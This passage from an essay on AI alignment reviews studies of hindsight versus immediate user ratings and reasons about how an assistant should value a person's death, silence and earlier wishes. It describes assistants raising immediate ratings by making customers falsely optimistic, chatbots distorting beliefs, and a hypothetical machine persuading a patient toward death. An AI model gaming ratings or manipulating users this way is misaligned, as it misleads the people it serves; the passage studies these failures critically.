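Recent experiments give developers good reason to pay more attention to what people think afterwards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants. One learned from ratings that simulated customers gave straight after a conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after seeing a simulated result of their purchase. 200 people each used one of the assistants to shop for products with particular features, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the assistant out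 of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective value of the choice, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at first, but the one trained on immediate ratings tended to leave them with the wrong product. Liang and colleagues explain that an assistant can raise its immediate ratings by making customers too optimistic. It can't raise hindsight ratings this way, because what it tells the customer doesn't change how the product turns out.

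Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study of real use, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. Eight people rated their conversations with chatbots, then reconsidered when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Of the 182 conversations recorded, 71 had both ratings. Trust fell in 32 of these and rose in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it no longer existed. The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among the five qualities compared, and only just (p = 0.045), so with eight participants it is suggestive at best.

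A much larger study gives less direct evidence for the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that a conversation might distort someone's beliefs or lead her to act against her own values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, users approved of those with a moderate or severe risk more often than usual. Some people who had sent messages written by the chatbot later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". *Position* (2026) argues more generally that ratings from a single session favour whatever feels good at the time over longer-term results.

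If developers respond by giving more weight to hindsight, their machines will probably serve living people better. But the change moves the machines towards the final standard, which provides no way to evaluate D. Simulating the future doesn't help either, because an accurate simulation of the time after Ana's death contains no Ana to give a rating. If a designer makes a simulated Ana give one anyway, the designer has chosen the rating.

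### Three candidate lessons

**Silence is not approval.** How much a machine should learn from silence depends on who is silent:

*odds that an outcome suits her, after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if it suits her ÷ chance of silence if it doesn't)*

Suppose Ana is alive, and would stay silent 80% of the time if she were content and 40% of the time if she weren't. Her silence then doubles the odds that she is content. If she is dead, both chances are 100%, so her silence doesn't change the odds. A machine should therefore infer nothing about contentment from a dead person's silence, but if it ignored silence from everyone, it would lose useful evidence about the living.

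The formula treats attitudes only as evidence. If Ana's good consisted entirely of her later attitude, the machine would need a different theory, because handling the evidence more carefully could not produce a ranking. Even where the lesson applies, it only removes a bad reason for choosing D and doesn't establish how bad D is.

**The zero level needs its own evidence.** This lesson follows from the algebra, at least for machines that use the standard formula on segments of equal length in which nobody dies. A single comparison between lives of different lengths can supply what is missing. Suppose the machine has learned that a healthy year is worth 3 more to Ana than a year in pain, but doesn't know what either is worth. She tells it, as she told the health interviewer, that seven healthy years and ten years in pain are equally good. If *x* is the value of a year in pain, and being dead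 counts as 0 in both cases, then:

*10x = 7(x + 3), so x = 7*

A healthy year is then worth 10. In practice, one answer would be weak evidence, since the values people give death in surveys depend heavily on how they imagine the circumstances. Their choices about risk could provide a check, though someone may avoid danger because she fears pain, or run risks because she doesn't know about them.

Sometimes a machine has to act before it has such evidence. Suppose it must decide whether to continue Ana's treatment, and it assigns equal probability to each of her next thirty years being worth 2 or −1.

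- Stopping the treatment now is worth 0.
- Continuing for thirty years whatever happens is worth (60 − 30) ÷ 2 = 15 on average.
- Continuing for a year, finding out from Ana and stopping if her life is bad is worth (60 − 1) ÷ 2 = 29.5.

Keeping her alive is valuable partly because she can then tell the machine what she wants. This is consistent with Armstrong's condition, which allows a machine to look for information to make better decisions. But prolonging her life can still be the wrong choice. If the bad possibility were a year of agony worth −100, continuing for a year would be worth (60 − 100) ÷ 2 = −20, and stopping would be better.

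**Attitudes held beforehand should count.** Ana cannot have an attitude to D after she dies, so if her own attitudes are to matter, some of them must come from before her death. The evidence about the zero level must also come from that period.

The main objection to having a machine keep serving the values it first learned is that this entrenches them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". In their example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still accepts some unhealthy ways of thinking. If it keeps serving those wishes, it will encourage habits he might otherwise have come to question. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine learns his values, it will act to keep him one. Updating the machine regularly may not help, because it may already have kept the person from changing, in which case he will repeat his earlier wishes.

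Serving someone's initial values can even make them lose those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that followed his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there.

We could limit the lesson by counting earlier attitudes as evidence without treating them as decisive. In the choice between L and C, a later Ana will exist, and what she would think is also evidence. For D, the machine could combine Ana's view tonight with its best estimate of how the missing years would have gone for her. That would protect the adolescent, who really does wish to die but would probably value the decades ahead of him. The designers would still have to decide how much weight to give his wish, and if they weight predicted years heavily, the machine could override someone who is dying and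 has thought carefully about refusing treatment.

How someone came to hold an attitude also matters. If the machine spent the evening persuading Ana that her life was complete, her view of D tonight shouldn't count for much. Giving more weight to views she held before the machine influenced her would remove its reason to persuade her. But it would also ignore anything true the machine had told her, for example about her prognosis.

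### Beyond preferences

All three lessons assume that a machine should decide by working out what Ana prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, which may not reduce to a single number. These preferences also change with time and context. The paper proposes instead that an AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards.

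Death seems a good case for their view. We don't expect nurses to estimate a patient's reward function before deciding not to kill her. A machine in a similar role could follow rules against killing people and in favour of respecting a considered refusal of treatment, without needing a number for D. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recommend ways of representing preferences that can leave two options unranked. A machine that used one could leave D's row empty instead of filling it with a zero.

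But the people who negotiate the standards will have to compare deaths with other harms. If a hospital's AI assistant has to recommend either a treatment that relieves pain or one that extends life, it can't decide by applying a rule against killing.
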